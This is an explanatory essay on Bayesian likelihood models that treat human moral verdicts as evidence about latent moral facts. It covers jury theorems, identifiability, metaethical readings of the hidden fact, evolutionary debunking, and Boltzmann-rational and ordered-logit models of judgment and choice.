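# Likelihood models linking human moral judgments to latent moral facts

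## What does it mean to treat a moral judgment as evidence?

A likelihood model of moral judgment assigns a probability to each possible verdict on an act, given some hidden moral fact about the act. A verdict is a person's answer when asked whether the act is wrong, permissible or better than another. Psychologists have built such models to explain how children learn the morality of the adults around them, and computer scientists have built them to turn many people's moral opinions into something a machine can act on.

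Treating a moral judgment as evidence means using it to infer something else. A child who hears her aunt condemn a theft has to work out what the aunt cares about to know what to think of the next case. The remark may mislead her, because the aunt may have been in a bad temper or misunderstood what had happened. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, write that what children observe reflects the moral theories of adults "only indirectly and noisily". The latent moral fact is the unobserved quantity that the learner tries to infer from the verdicts. Models define it differently, from a truth that holds for everyone to the values of a single person.

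### Ten verdicts on one act

A man dies after a painful night in hospital. His daughter asks the doctor whether he suffered, and the doctor says no. Suppose for now that there is a right answer, called the latent fact, about whether the lie was wrong or permissible, and that nobody knows what it is.

Before asking anyone, the learner (a person or a program) gives each answer a probability, called the prior, which here is 0.5. Ten people then hear the story, and seven say "wrong" and three say "permissible". To learn from these verdicts, the learner needs to know how probable they would be if the lie were wrong, and how probable if it were permissible. The simplest likelihood model assumes that everyone has the same reliability, meaning the probability that a person's verdict matches the latent fact, and that people err independently, although real crowds often don't. In this example, the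 reliability is 0.7.

If the lie was wrong, seven people judged it correctly and three were mistaken. The probability of those particular ten answers is 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 0.0022. If the lie was permissible, the seven were mistaken, and the probability is 0.3⁷ × 0.7³, or about 0.000075. The ratio of the first probability to the second is (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. The exponent is 4 because the three "permissible" verdicts cancel three of the seven "wrong" ones.

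Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before seeing the evidence by this ratio to give the odds afterward. Even odds times 30 gives 30 to 1, so the probability that the lie was wrong rises from 0.5 (the prior) to about 0.97 (the posterior). A learner who started with a prior of only 0.1 for "wrong" would reach about 0.77 from the same verdicts.

List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, gives the general form, which goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If each person has reliability p and the majority exceeds the minority by m people, the evidence ratio is (p/(1 − p))ᵐ. For a given p, the ratio depends only on the margin, not on the size of the group. Four people who all say "wrong" therefore provide as much evidence as a split of seven to three or 52 to 48, and a jury split 507 to 493 provides stronger evidence than a unanimous jury of twelve, because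 its margin is fourteen. In an example from Grossi (2021), *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, three voters with reliability 2/3 split two to one, and the posterior is 2/3, the same as one voter alone would give.

Everything so far has assumed the value 0.7. The cases below keep the seven-to-three split and the even prior but change the assumptions about the people.

| Assumed reliability | Evidence ratio for "wrong" | Posterior that the lie was wrong |
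|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6,561 to 1 | 0.9998 |
| 0.7 | about 30 to 1 | 0.97 |
| 0.6 | about 5 to 1 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | about 1 to 5 | 0.16 |

At 0.5, each person's verdict is no more informative than a coin toss, so the learner's belief does not change. At 0.4, people judge incorrectly more often than correctly, so a majority for "wrong" is evidence that the lie was permissible. The ten verdicts are the same in every row, but the reliability assumed beforehand determines whether they justify near certainty, have no effect, or support the opposite view.

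### The missing answer sheet

A hospital can estimate how often its radiologists misread scans, because biopsies later show which patients had a tumour. We have no comparable test for whether a doctor was wrong to lie. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) write that the main obstacle to automating ethical decisions is arguably the lack of a formal specification of true ethical principles, and ask how a society could agree on the truth when even ethicists cannot. Philosophers have an older form of this complaint. In *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, Irikefe describes an argument by Robert Cummins, Jonathan Weinberg and Avner Baz that because nobody can calibrate intuitions about cases, nobody can rule out that quirks of the human mind deeply distort the theories based on them.

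People's verdicts can themselves provide some evidence of how reliable they are. Romeijn and Atkinson (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, find it suspect that a jury split 56 to 44 should outweigh a unanimous jury of ten. Unanimity suggests that the jurors found the case clear, and a narrow split suggests that they found it hard. Romeijn and Atkinson therefore treat reliability as unknown, initially equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1, and update it using the vote. On their formula, the posterior probability that the majority is right is above 0.999 for the unanimous ten but only about 0.88 for the divided hundred. For a vote of seven to three it is 0.89, compared with 0.97 when reliability is fixed at 0.7.

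But Romeijn and Atkinson assume from the start that reliability is at least 0.5, and their result depends on that assumption. If reliability is instead distributed evenly between 0 and 1, the votes no longer favour either answer. This is because any set of verdicts is exactly as probable if the lie was wrong and people are right 70% of the time as it is if the lie was permissible and people are right 30% of the time. More verdicts on the lie would not distinguish these two possibilities, and neither would verdicts on other acts, unless at least one of the answers were known independently. The latent fact is therefore not identifiable, which in statistics means that no amount of data of this kind would determine it.

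What licenses the assumption that people do better than a coin, then? Killoren (2010), in *Moral Intuitions, Reliability and Disagreement*, sets up the problem with two men who both want only to do the right thing. Jeb consults his intuition and Matt tosses a coin, and Killoren asks whether there is good reason to think that Jeb does no better than Matt. Even a slight edge would matter. A coin that lands heads 50.1% of the time is worth betting on, as he points out, though it hardly justifies a belief about the next toss. (Ten judges with a reliability of 0.501, split seven to three, would move an even prior to 0.504.)

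Killoren doubts that psychologists could settle whether moral intuitions are reliable by finding out how the brain produces them. Whatever mechanism they find will produce the intuitions people already find plausible, so people will think it works properly. Reliability would fall below 0.5 if a demon who knew the moral truth fed people falsehoods, but that is a remote worry about moral judgment as a whole. Reliability below 0.5 is a less remote worry on particular questions. People brought up to regard slavery as natural could be wrong about slavery most of the time while being right about theft and cruelty, and a single reliability figure for all moral questions hides this difference.

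The same gap makes it hard to say whose verdicts deserve more weight. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that on controversial moral questions, people have no reason to think themselves less likely to err than those who disagree with them. According to the Prindle Institute's *What Should You Do in the Face of Moral Disagreement?*, her reason is that there is no independent way to identify the more reliable party. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, replies that on some issues, such as marriage equality and gender equality, one side can reasonably claim the advantage. If he is right, some moral answers can be used to check people's reliability, but anyone who uses them has to take a moral position first.

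A researcher can test some aspects of moral judgment without ground truth. *BASIL* (2025), a paper on sycophancy in language models, treats moral judgment as a task with no ground truth and examines how a model's probabilities change with new information. In one of its cases, Anna skipped a friend's wedding because it was too far away. When told that Anna supports three children and cannot take more days off work, a model should think it more likely that people will judge the act moral. This tests whether the model's reasoning is consistent, but a model with perfectly coherent probabilities could still start from a bad prior.

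### Four explanations of the same split

Seven to three, in the example, came from people who slipped at random. Other stories fit the same numbers.

Noise is random variation in verdicts with no consistent direction. Suppose the lie was wrong, and each of ten people independently has a 30% chance of giving the wrong verdict because they misread the story or answered in a hurry. Then a seven-to-three split is the most likely result, occurring about 27% of the time.

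Bias is an influence that consistently pushes verdicts in one direction, away from the latent fact. For example, people might condemn too readily because "wrong" sounds like the conscientious answer. List's paper considers jurors who are better at recognising guilt than innocence, and the same idea applies to moral judgments. Suppose people call a wrong act "wrong" with probability 0.95, but call a permissible act "permissible" with probability only 0.55. Both figures are better than chance. Yet seven "wrong" votes out of ten are about 7 times as likely for a permissible lie as for a wrong one. The expected number of "wrong" votes is nine or ten if the lie is wrong, and four or five if it is permissible.

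Value pluralism is the view that people can hold different moral values without any of them being mistaken. On this reading, seven of the ten put honesty first, three put mercy first, and each applied those values correctly to the doctor. The split then measures how values are spread among those asked, and there is no single fact about the lie for the votes to estimate. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model allows for this, because its latent quantity is a set of weights for how much a person cares about kin, members of the same group, everyone, and so on. Each person's weights vary around a group average, and the learner uses Bayes' rule to infer both. Some societies regard favouring a relative as corruption and others as a duty, and the model can represent either view without marking either set of weights as mistaken.

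A moral error is a verdict that conflicts with the latent moral fact, even if the person holds it sincerely and consistently over time. The three dissenters may wrongly believe that a kind motive excuses any lie. Or the seven may follow a rule against lying that is too strict, and the three are right. The term overlaps with the others because a bias can cause a moral error, but an error can also come from careful reflection on a false principle.

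Killoren distinguishes disagreement between people from one person's disagreement with herself on different occasions, and this gives a partial test. If the split is noise, some of the ten people should change their answers when asked the same question next month. Under the other three explanations, the same seven people could give the same answer again, so repeating the question can't distinguish between those three.

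### Why a learner cannot do without a model

Designers who train a system directly on the labels must still choose a target to represent the ten verdicts. A majority label records only "wrong". A soft label records the share of annotators (the people who supply the labels) who gave each verdict, which is 0.7 for "wrong". The posterior, at a reliability of 0.7, was 0.97. The soft label and the posterior are different quantities. If 700 people said "wrong" and 300 disagreed, the soft label would still be 0.7, but the posterior would be almost exactly 1. The soft label is the natural target for predicting what the next person will say, while the posterior is the right target if there is a single moral fact and the likelihood model is correct.

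Majority vote also rests on a likelihood model when the aim is to find a correct answer. Grossi shows that with two options, and independent voters who share a reliability above 0.5, the majority's choice is the maximum-likelihood answer, the one under which the observed votes are most probable. If their reliability is below 0.5, the minority's choice is the maximum-likelihood answer. Noothigattu and colleagues quote an earlier proposal by Conitzer and others that pooling many people's moral views might yield a system morally better than any one person, since "idiosyncratic moral mistakes made by individual humans are washed out in the aggregate". This argument depends on the mistakes being independent, because adding more people further entrenches a bias or error that most of them share.

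Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, ask which other voting rules are maximum likelihood estimators under some noise model. If voters err independently and in the same way, only some common rules are. Without independence, every rule is, but only trivially, because one can invent a pattern of errors to fit any rule. So the claim that majority vote "assumes" a noise model is informative only when combined with some restriction on how people err.

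Treating a moral judgment as evidence makes sense only for someone who is trying to estimate something. Conitzer and Sandholm contrast two views of voting. On the first, votes are noisy estimates of which option is really better. On the second, they are preferences, and the group needs a compromise among them. Majority rule has a good defence on the second view as well. Kenneth May's 1952 theorem shows that, with two options and an odd number of voters, it is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, always picks a single winner and never turns against an option for gaining support. The theorem doesn't assume that either option is really better. Designers who defend majority labels on these grounds can therefore claim that their procedure is fair, but they have no basis for scoring the minority's verdicts as mistakes. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) compares language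 models with human annotators on more than 250,000 annotations of moral content. It also uses a likelihood model, but one that models the annotators' disagreement directly instead of assuming a fixed correct label.

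## What is the hidden moral fact supposed to be?

The calculation about the doctor's lie assumed that the lie was either wrong or permissible, but didn't specify what would make it so. What makes it so doesn't affect how Bayes' rule works, but it determines what the posterior of 0.97 is a probability of, and which of the ten people made a mistake. Philosophers and modellers interpret the hidden moral fact in four main ways.

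| Reading | What "the lie was wrong" means | When a verdict is an error | What the likelihood must describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent fact | It was wrong whatever anyone thinks, now or after reflection | When it conflicts with that fact, even if everyone agrees with it | How human judgment responds to facts that do not depend on it |
| Idealised verdict | People would condemn it if they knew the facts and reflected well | When the person would withdraw it after such reflection | How hurried or partial verdicts depart from reflective ones |
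| Shared norm | The community has a norm against such lies | When it misstates the norm | How the norm and people's own desires together shape what they say and do |
| Personal values | It goes against what this particular person values | When she misapplies her own values | How her values produce her verdicts, including her slips |

### A fact that holds whatever anyone thinks

Moral realists in the strict sense hold the independent-fact reading. Street (2006) argues against their view in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* and defines it as the claim that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including our desires, approvals and judgments, and the attitudes we would have after reflection. According to a realist, Hitler was depraved whatever he or anyone else might think about it. Some realists, among whom Street counts Thomas Nagel and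 T. M. Scanlon, think that such truths are not natural facts. Others think they are identical to natural facts, much as water is identical to H₂O.

This reading allows for the largest errors. A society could approve of slavery unanimously, reflect on it for centuries and still be wrong. The reading also requires the strongest assumption from a likelihood model, because setting reliability at 0.7 assumes that moral judgments respond to facts that people did not create.

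### The verdict of better-placed judges

Many philosophers do tie rightness to judgment, but under better conditions than the ten people had. *Realism, Moral* (2014) lists proposals that identify value with what people would prefer if they had full information, or with what an impartial spectator would approve of. The ideal observer that Roderick Firth described in 1952 knows every non-moral fact. On theories like his, the lie is wrong *because* the observer would disapprove of it, and the observer isn't just very good at detecting wrongness.

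An ideal observer can't be surveyed, but Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, offers something closer to a sampling plan. He starts by picking out competent judges, who have at least normal intelligence, know the relevant facts, try to allow for their own prejudices, and can imagine other people's interests as if those interests were their own. He doesn't define them by the principles they hold, because that would make it circular to test principles against their verdicts.

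Rawls keeps only the "considered" judgments of these people. The judge must have nothing to fear or gain from the decision, have looked into the facts and heard all sides, and feel certain of her verdict. She must not have reached it by consciously applying a moral theory. The case must be a real conflict of interests, not a hypothetical one. The verdict must also be stable, meaning competent judges elsewhere and at other times have decided similar cases the same way.

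He then looks for principles that would reproduce these judgments case by case, which he calls an explication. His reason for trusting the result resembles Condorcet's: once the principles cover many people's judgments on many kinds of case, "individual predilections will tend to be canceled out". (The developers of Delphi, who trained a language model on crowd workers' moral verdicts, appeal to this paper.)

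The stability condition would remove much of the data a likelihood model usually uses. If a third of competent judges decide a case one way, a third the other way and the rest can't say, Rawls counts none of those verdicts, because he thinks it unreasonable to trust a judgment on which competent people disagree. A seven-to-three split on the doctor's lie would probably fail the condition too, and the ban on hypothetical cases would exclude the story whatever the split. A learner who followed Rawls would learn principles from cases on which judges agree and extend them to contested ones. Rawls also tests principles on contested cases, by asking whether they can settle a dispute, such as the one over punishment, to the satisfaction of nearly all competent judges.

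Considered judgments can still be mistaken. People often blame others for traits that no one could change by choice. When shown a rule against such blame, they frequently decide that the rule is right and their judgment was wrong. Rawls counts this in the rule's favour, and hopes to find a factual mistake or a narrow bias behind the judgment they gave up. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he developed this idea into reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and judgments to fit each other until they agree. On this view, an error is a judgment that would not survive the process.

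R. M. Hare and Peter Singer accused Rawls of subjectivism, and Singer also accused him of relativism. O'Neil, in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, replies that objectivity in ethics, as in science, requires only a rational procedure for justifying principles. But O'Neil grants that different societies could conceivably reach conflicting but equally valid sets of judgments. Each society would then have its own latent fact, and a learner who pooled their judgments would be estimating a mixture of several facts as if it were one.

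### What a community expects

Sometimes a learner only wants to know which rules people follow in a particular place. A visitor to a foreign cafeteria sees someone cross the room to return a tray. That person may like returning trays, or there may be a norm. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) models how people decide between these explanations. The norm either exists or doesn't, and everyone present shares it, but each person also has their own desires. In the fullest model, the norm influences what people want and also directly affects what they do.

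Because desires are separate from the norm, a violation doesn't refute it. If Bailey leaves a tray on the table, a norm of returning trays becomes less likely, though Bailey may just not have felt like walking. If Casey then asks Bailey to return the tray, the norm becomes more likely again.

Tan and Ong tested the idea on 200 Americans, using one story about trays and another about littering. For each story, some participants estimated the inputs to Bayes' rule, such as how likely a person is to litter if there is a norm against it and she wants to. Others estimated the output directly, such as how likely it is that the norm exists after someone objects. Tan and Ong then calculated the output from the inputs and compared it with the direct estimates. In the littering story, the correlation was 0.93 for the fullest model, 0.77 for a model with desires alone and 0.46 for one with norms alone.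 The tray story was less clear, since the model with desires alone did as well as the fullest one, at 0.94.

The study is about how people infer norms, and its model applies to bad norms as well as good ones. A learner could use the model to discover that a village shuns a certain family. A villager who says "we all shun them, and it's wrong" describes the norm correctly and also judges it. A learner who treats her judgment as a report of the norm has the wrong likelihood.

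### What one person cares about

The personal-values reading naturally suits an assistant that acts for one person. It also fits the individual weights in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model, which describe how much someone cares about kin, group members and others. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an artificial agent that has a probability distribution over values and updates it as information comes in.

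Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI alignment, uses the term *ideal target* for what such an agent is trying to find. The agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, but the numbers depend on facts that the agent may not know. The ideal target is the utility function the agent would have if it knew those facts. If chocolate is worth €8 in worlds where the sky is blue and €5 in all others, the ideal target values it at €8, because the sky is blue. The definition doesn't specify which facts should determine the numbers. A designer could choose a person's present values, her reflective ones, her community's norms or an independent moral truth.

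Whatever hidden fact the designer chooses, some conceivable observation must provide evidence about it. Arbital's *Moral uncertainty* imagines an agent whose true utilities depend on a coin that someone flipped inside a sealed box and then blew up. The agent can never find out how the coin landed, so it will forever act as if it had a single utility function, the average of the two possible ones.

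A person can also be wrong about what is good for her. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) summarises Peter Railton's account, on which something is good for a person if a fully rational and fully informed version of her would want her actual self to desire it. The daughter at the hospital might want the comforting answer now, but her informed self would know how she would feel on discovering the lie years later, and would want her to want the truth. Full information might not settle every question, though. Someone unsure whether she cares about the suffering of fish could learn everything about fish and still be unsure. If so, there is no definite fact about her values on that point for the learner to find.

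### From what people judge to what is right

Even if a model predicts people's verdicts perfectly, the labels "wrongness" and "what this population disapproves of" would fit its latent variable equally well. Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, separates what a population thinks should be done from what the learner itself should conclude. A bigot's post on Twitter is evidence about the population, but Olson argues that a system that uses such posts to form its own moral views will be right only if it is lucky with its data. His example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took down the same day it picked up abusive opinions from Twitter users.

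Olson proposes a test for this dependence on luck. Researchers would train a system on correct verdicts and then on the same verdicts reversed. Its answers about conventions, such as wearing a suit to a meeting, should change, but its answers about killing should not. The simple learner from the ten-verdict example would fail because it assumes that people are right 70% of the time. If enough people approved of killing, it would classify killing as permissible.

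Inferring what is right from what people judge requires an assumption that links the two. In the ten-verdict example, the assumption was that people call an act wrong more often when it is wrong than when it isn't. More verdicts alone can't establish this. Olson would build in a few moral axioms, such as one against harming others, and check learned norms against them. He says training should not be able to override these axioms, which in Bayesian terms means giving them a prior of exactly 1. He also takes seriously the objection that such axioms are only the verdicts of the people who wrote them, given higher status.

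The idealised-verdict reading assumes that ordinary verdicts resemble reflective ones, which researchers can partly test by giving people more information and time. It also assumes that the reflective verdict is what makes an act right, which no experiment could test.

A learner can infer a community's norms or a person's values without assuming anything about what is right. Deciding that a machine *should* follow those norms or serve that person does require a moral assumption. A designer who takes the hidden fact to be a community's norms or a person's values still has to make that decision before the system acts.

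### If the verdicts would have been the same anyway

Street's paper challenges the bridging assumption on the independent-fact reading. She begins with how natural selection influenced what people value. People nearly everywhere think that survival is worth seeking, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favors. Ancestors who felt this way would have left more descendants. Street thinks selection acted on basic tendencies, some of which we share with chimpanzees, and that these tendencies then shaped our considered judgments. She admits the evolutionary details are speculative.

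Realists then have to explain how natural selection relates to the independent moral truths. If there is no relation, Street argues, trusting our judgments is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat.

In the terms of a likelihood model, the evidence from one "wrong" verdict is

P("wrong" | the lie was wrong) ÷ P("wrong" | the lie was permissible).

If selection would have made people equally likely to say "wrong" whether or not the act is wrong, the likelihood ratio is 1. The posterior then equals the prior, and further verdicts don't change it because each one multiplies the odds by 1. A reliability of 0.5 has the same effect, but the verdicts in that case looked like coin tosses, whereas these would carry no information about the fact even if people were unanimous, confident and consistent for life.

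Most moral realists think that basic moral truths could not have been different, so "if the lie had been permissible" may describe something impossible. The probabilities therefore have to express the learner's uncertainty about which moral standard is correct, not how often moral facts vary.

A ratio of 1 is also not enough to establish Street's own conclusion that most of our judgments about value would probably be false. It only leaves the learner with her prior. To reach Street's conclusion, she needs a prior that spreads belief thinly over very many possible moral standards, and Street does appeal to the "huge universe" of possible judgments and truths.

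Even partial influence can make the verdicts much weaker evidence. Suppose forces with no connection to the moral facts settle 90% of verdicts and produce "wrong" 70% of the time. The other 10% come from a moral sense with a reliability of 0.7. The probability of a "wrong" verdict is then 0.70 if the lie was wrong and 0.66 if it was permissible, so the seven-to-three split gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.04 to 1 instead of 30 to 1. A large enough sample could still separate 70% from 66%, but only if the learner knew exactly how strongly the unrelated forces favored "wrong". If they produced "wrong" 74% of the time, about 70% of people would condemn even a permissible lie.

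Realists can reply that reflection corrects for evolution's influence. Street answers that people can only test a value judgment against other value judgments, so if evolution has distorted all of them, it has also distorted the ones used to make corrections. Realists can also reply that selection tracked the truth. Derek Parfit suggested that humans evolved to respond to reasons as cheetahs evolved to run fast, and if he is right, the ratio is above 1. Street thinks this is bad science. Parents who judged that they should care for their children left more descendants because they cared for them, and this explanation works whether or not the judgment was true. Selection also explains why people favour their own group over outsiders, which truth-tracking can't explain if, as many now think, that tendency is mistaken. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends tracking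 and argues that the three main objections to it fail.

In another reply, realists consider two cases. If pain is usually bad and pleasure usually good, then natural selection gave creatures many true beliefs about value without tracking value, because it made them suffer from what harmed them and enjoy what helped them. If pain is not usually bad, then a great many of our judgments are false and the sceptic is right. Either way, the realist says, evolution adds no new reason for doubt. This may rescue the truth of our judgments, but it doesn't make them evidence of moral facts, because the learner's prior must already include the knowledge that pain is bad.

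Realists who identify moral facts with natural facts can more easily explain how a verdict could depend on a moral fact. Railton (1986), in *Moral realism*, holds that facts about what is valuable or right may help cause our beliefs, which is the dependence a likelihood model needs. Street replies that the difficulty recurs, because people also need some way to know *which* natural facts are the moral ones.

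Rawls would have set all of this aside. He says objectivity depends only on having a reasonable procedure for reaching decisions, so it doesn't matter whether considered judgments come from a perception of moral properties or from emotions with social causes. Someone who wants principles that fit the judgments can take that position. Using a likelihood model on the independent-fact reading rules it out, because the model is itself a claim about how the judgments depend on the fact.

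### What an anti-realist can use

Street holds that truths about value depend on our attitudes, including the ones evolution gave us. On this view, verdicts carry information about value for much the same reason that a person's shopping carries information about her tastes. Verdicts can still be wrong. Someone who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment, but would give up that thought in reflective equilibrium, is mistaken by a standard that his own attitudes set. Street can therefore use the idealised-verdict and personal-values readings. She also counts Railton's account of a person's good as attitude-dependent, despite the title of his paper, because on that account a change in someone's informed desires would change what is good for that person.

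This answers the debunking argument without showing that people are reliable. Verdicts can carry information about what someone would think after reflection and still be wrong more often than right. Relativists can use the shared-norm reading, and even someone who thinks all moral claims are false can use either that reading or the personal-values reading as social science.

Expressivists hold that "the lie was wrong" expresses an attitude such as disapproval and does not report a fact. They too can model norms, values and the attitudes people would have after reflection, since those are ordinary facts about people. But they have difficulty interpreting the posterior. If judging the lie wrong means disapproving of it, they need to explain what being 97% sure that it was wrong means. It can't just be strong disapproval, because someone can be certain that a small lie is slightly wrong and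 only half convinced that eating meat is gravely wrong. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) has a chapter on expressivism and moral certainty that draws on papers by Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson. Until expressivists have an answer, they can use the 0.97 as a forecast of someone's attitudes, but not as the probability that the lie was wrong.

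## How does the Boltzmann-rational model turn a moral value into a verdict?

The Boltzmann-rational model gives every option a value, and the larger the gap in value between two options, the more likely people are to judge the higher-valued one better. The simple model would instead give each of the ten people who judged the doctor's lie the same 70% chance of being right on any other question. That is implausible, because almost everyone agrees that torturing a child is worse than telling a white lie, while plenty of thoughtful people disagree about the doctor. The Boltzmann-rational model is named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose formula for how molecules spread over energy levels has the same mathematical form.

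Suppose the doctor can tell the daughter the truth (option A) or lie to her (option B), and write u_A and u_B for the values of the two. The probability that a person judges A better is

P(A judged better than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u_A − u_B))).

The rationality parameter β sets how closely verdicts follow value. At β = 0 people answer at random, and when β is large they almost always favour the better option. If one option is better by one unit, they favour it with probability 0.62 at β = 0.5, 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.88 at β = 2.

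| How much better A is | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.998 |

A learner uses the formula in reverse, to infer values from verdicts. Suppose she thinks the truth is equally likely to be better or worse by one unit, and seven out of ten people then favour the truth. Each verdict shifts the odds by a factor of exp(β) towards the option it favours, so the margin of four gives an evidence ratio of exp(4β). That is about 7 to 1 at β = 0.5, 55 to 1 at β = 1 and 3,000 to 1 at β = 2. The result depends heavily on the assumed β, as it did earlier on the assumed reliability.

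### Where the exponential comes from

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the formula in 1959 from a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this condition, if people favour the truth over the lie by three to one, they should still do so when the doctor could also say nothing. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) sets out the argument, which assumes that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their values. The odds of A against C must then equal the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C, while the differences in value add up. Only an exponential rule turns sums into products and gives better options better odds. With any number of options, the probability of picking each is proportional to exp(βu), a rule known as softmax. With two options, softmax reduces to the formula above, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry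 model.

The argument needs at least three options. Pitis points out that with only two, any rule that increases with the difference in value satisfies Luce's condition, so a survey in which people only compare pairs could justify many other curves. Pitis offers the condition as a standard for how an artificial agent should choose, so whether people's moral verdicts meet it is a separate, empirical question.

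The Boltzmann formula also follows from a model of random errors in judgment. Each time a person considers an option, its apparent value is its real value plus a random error, and she favours whichever option appears better. She therefore picks the worse option only when the errors favour it by more than the real difference in value. The economist Daniel McFadden built models of choice on this idea, with errors that follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The difference between two independent Gumbel errors follows a logistic distribution, which gives the Boltzmann formula exactly. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) states that, for β = 1, the difference in apparent value must follow a logistic distribution centred on the real difference, with a scale of one. In general, β is one divided by the scale of the noise, so noisier judges have a lower β.

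The statistician Robin Plackett extended the rule to rankings. A person chooses a first-place option by softmax, then chooses second place from the remaining options the same way, and so on. If three options have values of 2, 1 and 0 and β is 1, she puts the best one first with probability 0.67 and then orders the other two correctly with probability 0.73, so she produces the correct ranking about 49% of the time.

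Louis Thurstone proposed an older model in 1927, with Gaussian errors. Noothigattu and colleagues define both this model, which they call Thurstone–Mosteller, and the Gumbel version, and build their voting system on the Gaussian one. Once their scales match, the two models nearly agree on moderate differences but diverge on large ones. If both give a 0.73 probability of favouring the better option at a difference of one unit, then at five units about one person in 150 favours the worse option under the Boltzmann model, and about one in 970 under the Gaussian model. A few people who approve of an atrocity, or who clicked the wrong button, therefore shift a Gaussian fit more.

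Luce's condition fails when options resemble each other. In Pitis's example, a language model chooses among eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. Softmax gives the paraphrases 91% of the probability and the one distinct answer 9%. The same could happen in a moral survey where people value truth and lying equally. Half should pick the truth, but the model predicts only a quarter if the questionnaire lists three wordings of the lie. McFadden's nested logit model remedies this by grouping similar options and assuming that people choose a group first, then an option within it.

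### Wrong, acceptable or good

People often judge a single act without comparing it to another. To model this, the learner adds thresholds to the value scale. A person calls the act "wrong" if its apparent value falls below a lower threshold, "good" if it lies above an upper one, and "acceptable" if it lies between them. With logistic errors,

P("wrong") = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(c₁ − u))) and P("good") = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u − c₂))),

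where c₁ and c₂ are the two thresholds, and "acceptable" gets the rest. Statisticians know this as the ordered logit model. If the thresholds are −1 and 1, β is 1 and the lie has a value of −1, then 50% of verdicts will be "wrong", 38% "acceptable" and 12% "good".

With thresholds, the likelihood depends partly on how people use moral words. Someone who assigns the lie the same value but sets the lower threshold at 0 will call it wrong 73% of the time. A learner that assumes everyone has the same thresholds will mistake this person's stricter use of "wrong" for a difference in values.

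Graded verdicts also contain information that comparisons lack. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding a constant to every score doesn't change the differences between scores, so it doesn't change the predicted comparisons either. A learner that sees only comparisons can therefore infer that lying is worse than telling the truth, but not whether lying is wrong.

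### Judging an act and choosing it

The formula began as a model of choice, and many people still use it that way. It can also describe moral judgments, but u then stands for something different. A chooser pursues an outcome that she will have to live with, whereas a judge reports a comparison and may never be affected by the act.

In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) asked people to choose between two ways of dividing payoffs between themselves and a passive partner, and modelled the choices with softmax. Most people gave a stranger's payoff some positive weight, but weighted their own about nine times as heavily. A learner that treated these choices as moral judgments would infer that people think a stranger counts for a ninth of what they count for themselves. This self-favouring doesn't arise when someone judges a division between two strangers, because she has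 no payoff of her own at stake.

Moral judgments and choices differ even when nobody has to act. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013) gave 240 students dilemmas in which sacrificing one person or a few would save more. After each dilemma, the students answered "Is it acceptable to…?" and then "Would you…?". They judged the sacrifice acceptable 43% of the time and said they would make it 51% of the time. A Boltzmann model fitted to the average judgment gives the sacrifice a slightly lower value than refusing, while one fitted to the average choice gives it a slightly higher value.

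The students' relationship to the victim affected whether they said they would make the sacrifice more than whether they called it acceptable. When the victim was a parent, sibling or child, 38% of answers called the sacrifice acceptable and 30% said "I would". When the victim was a stranger, the figures were 50% and 58%. The number of lives saved affected both answers about equally. The choices were hypothetical, and each student answered the two questions one after the other, which could have made the answers more alike or more different. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* describes a similar study of 102 students. Those with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would make the sacrifice, but no more likely to call it acceptable.

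Real conduct can diverge further. *Dynamic complexity of moral motivation* describes an experiment where participants met a person in distress and could help only by disrupting the study. In interviews afterwards, 72% said that helping was the right thing to do, yet 57% had not helped, so at least 29% had failed to do what they later called right. The paper argues that those who walked past had judged, at that moment, that they should not help. On that reading, their interview answers were a second judgment, perhaps made partly to look decent. A learner could instead take the later statement as the verdict and the conduct as a lapse.

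The wish to look good can affect any verdict, because giving a verdict is an action with consequences for the speaker. Suppose the doctor's lie is really better than the truth by half a unit, but siding with honesty earns a speaker credit worth one unit to her. At β = 1, 62% of people will say that the truth was better. A learner whose likelihood leaves out the credit will then rank the options in the wrong order, and a noise model alone cannot correct such directional errors. People may also misreport to influence a decision. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) defines a truthful report as a random draw from the Bradley–Terry model and allows for people reporting something else when it serves them.

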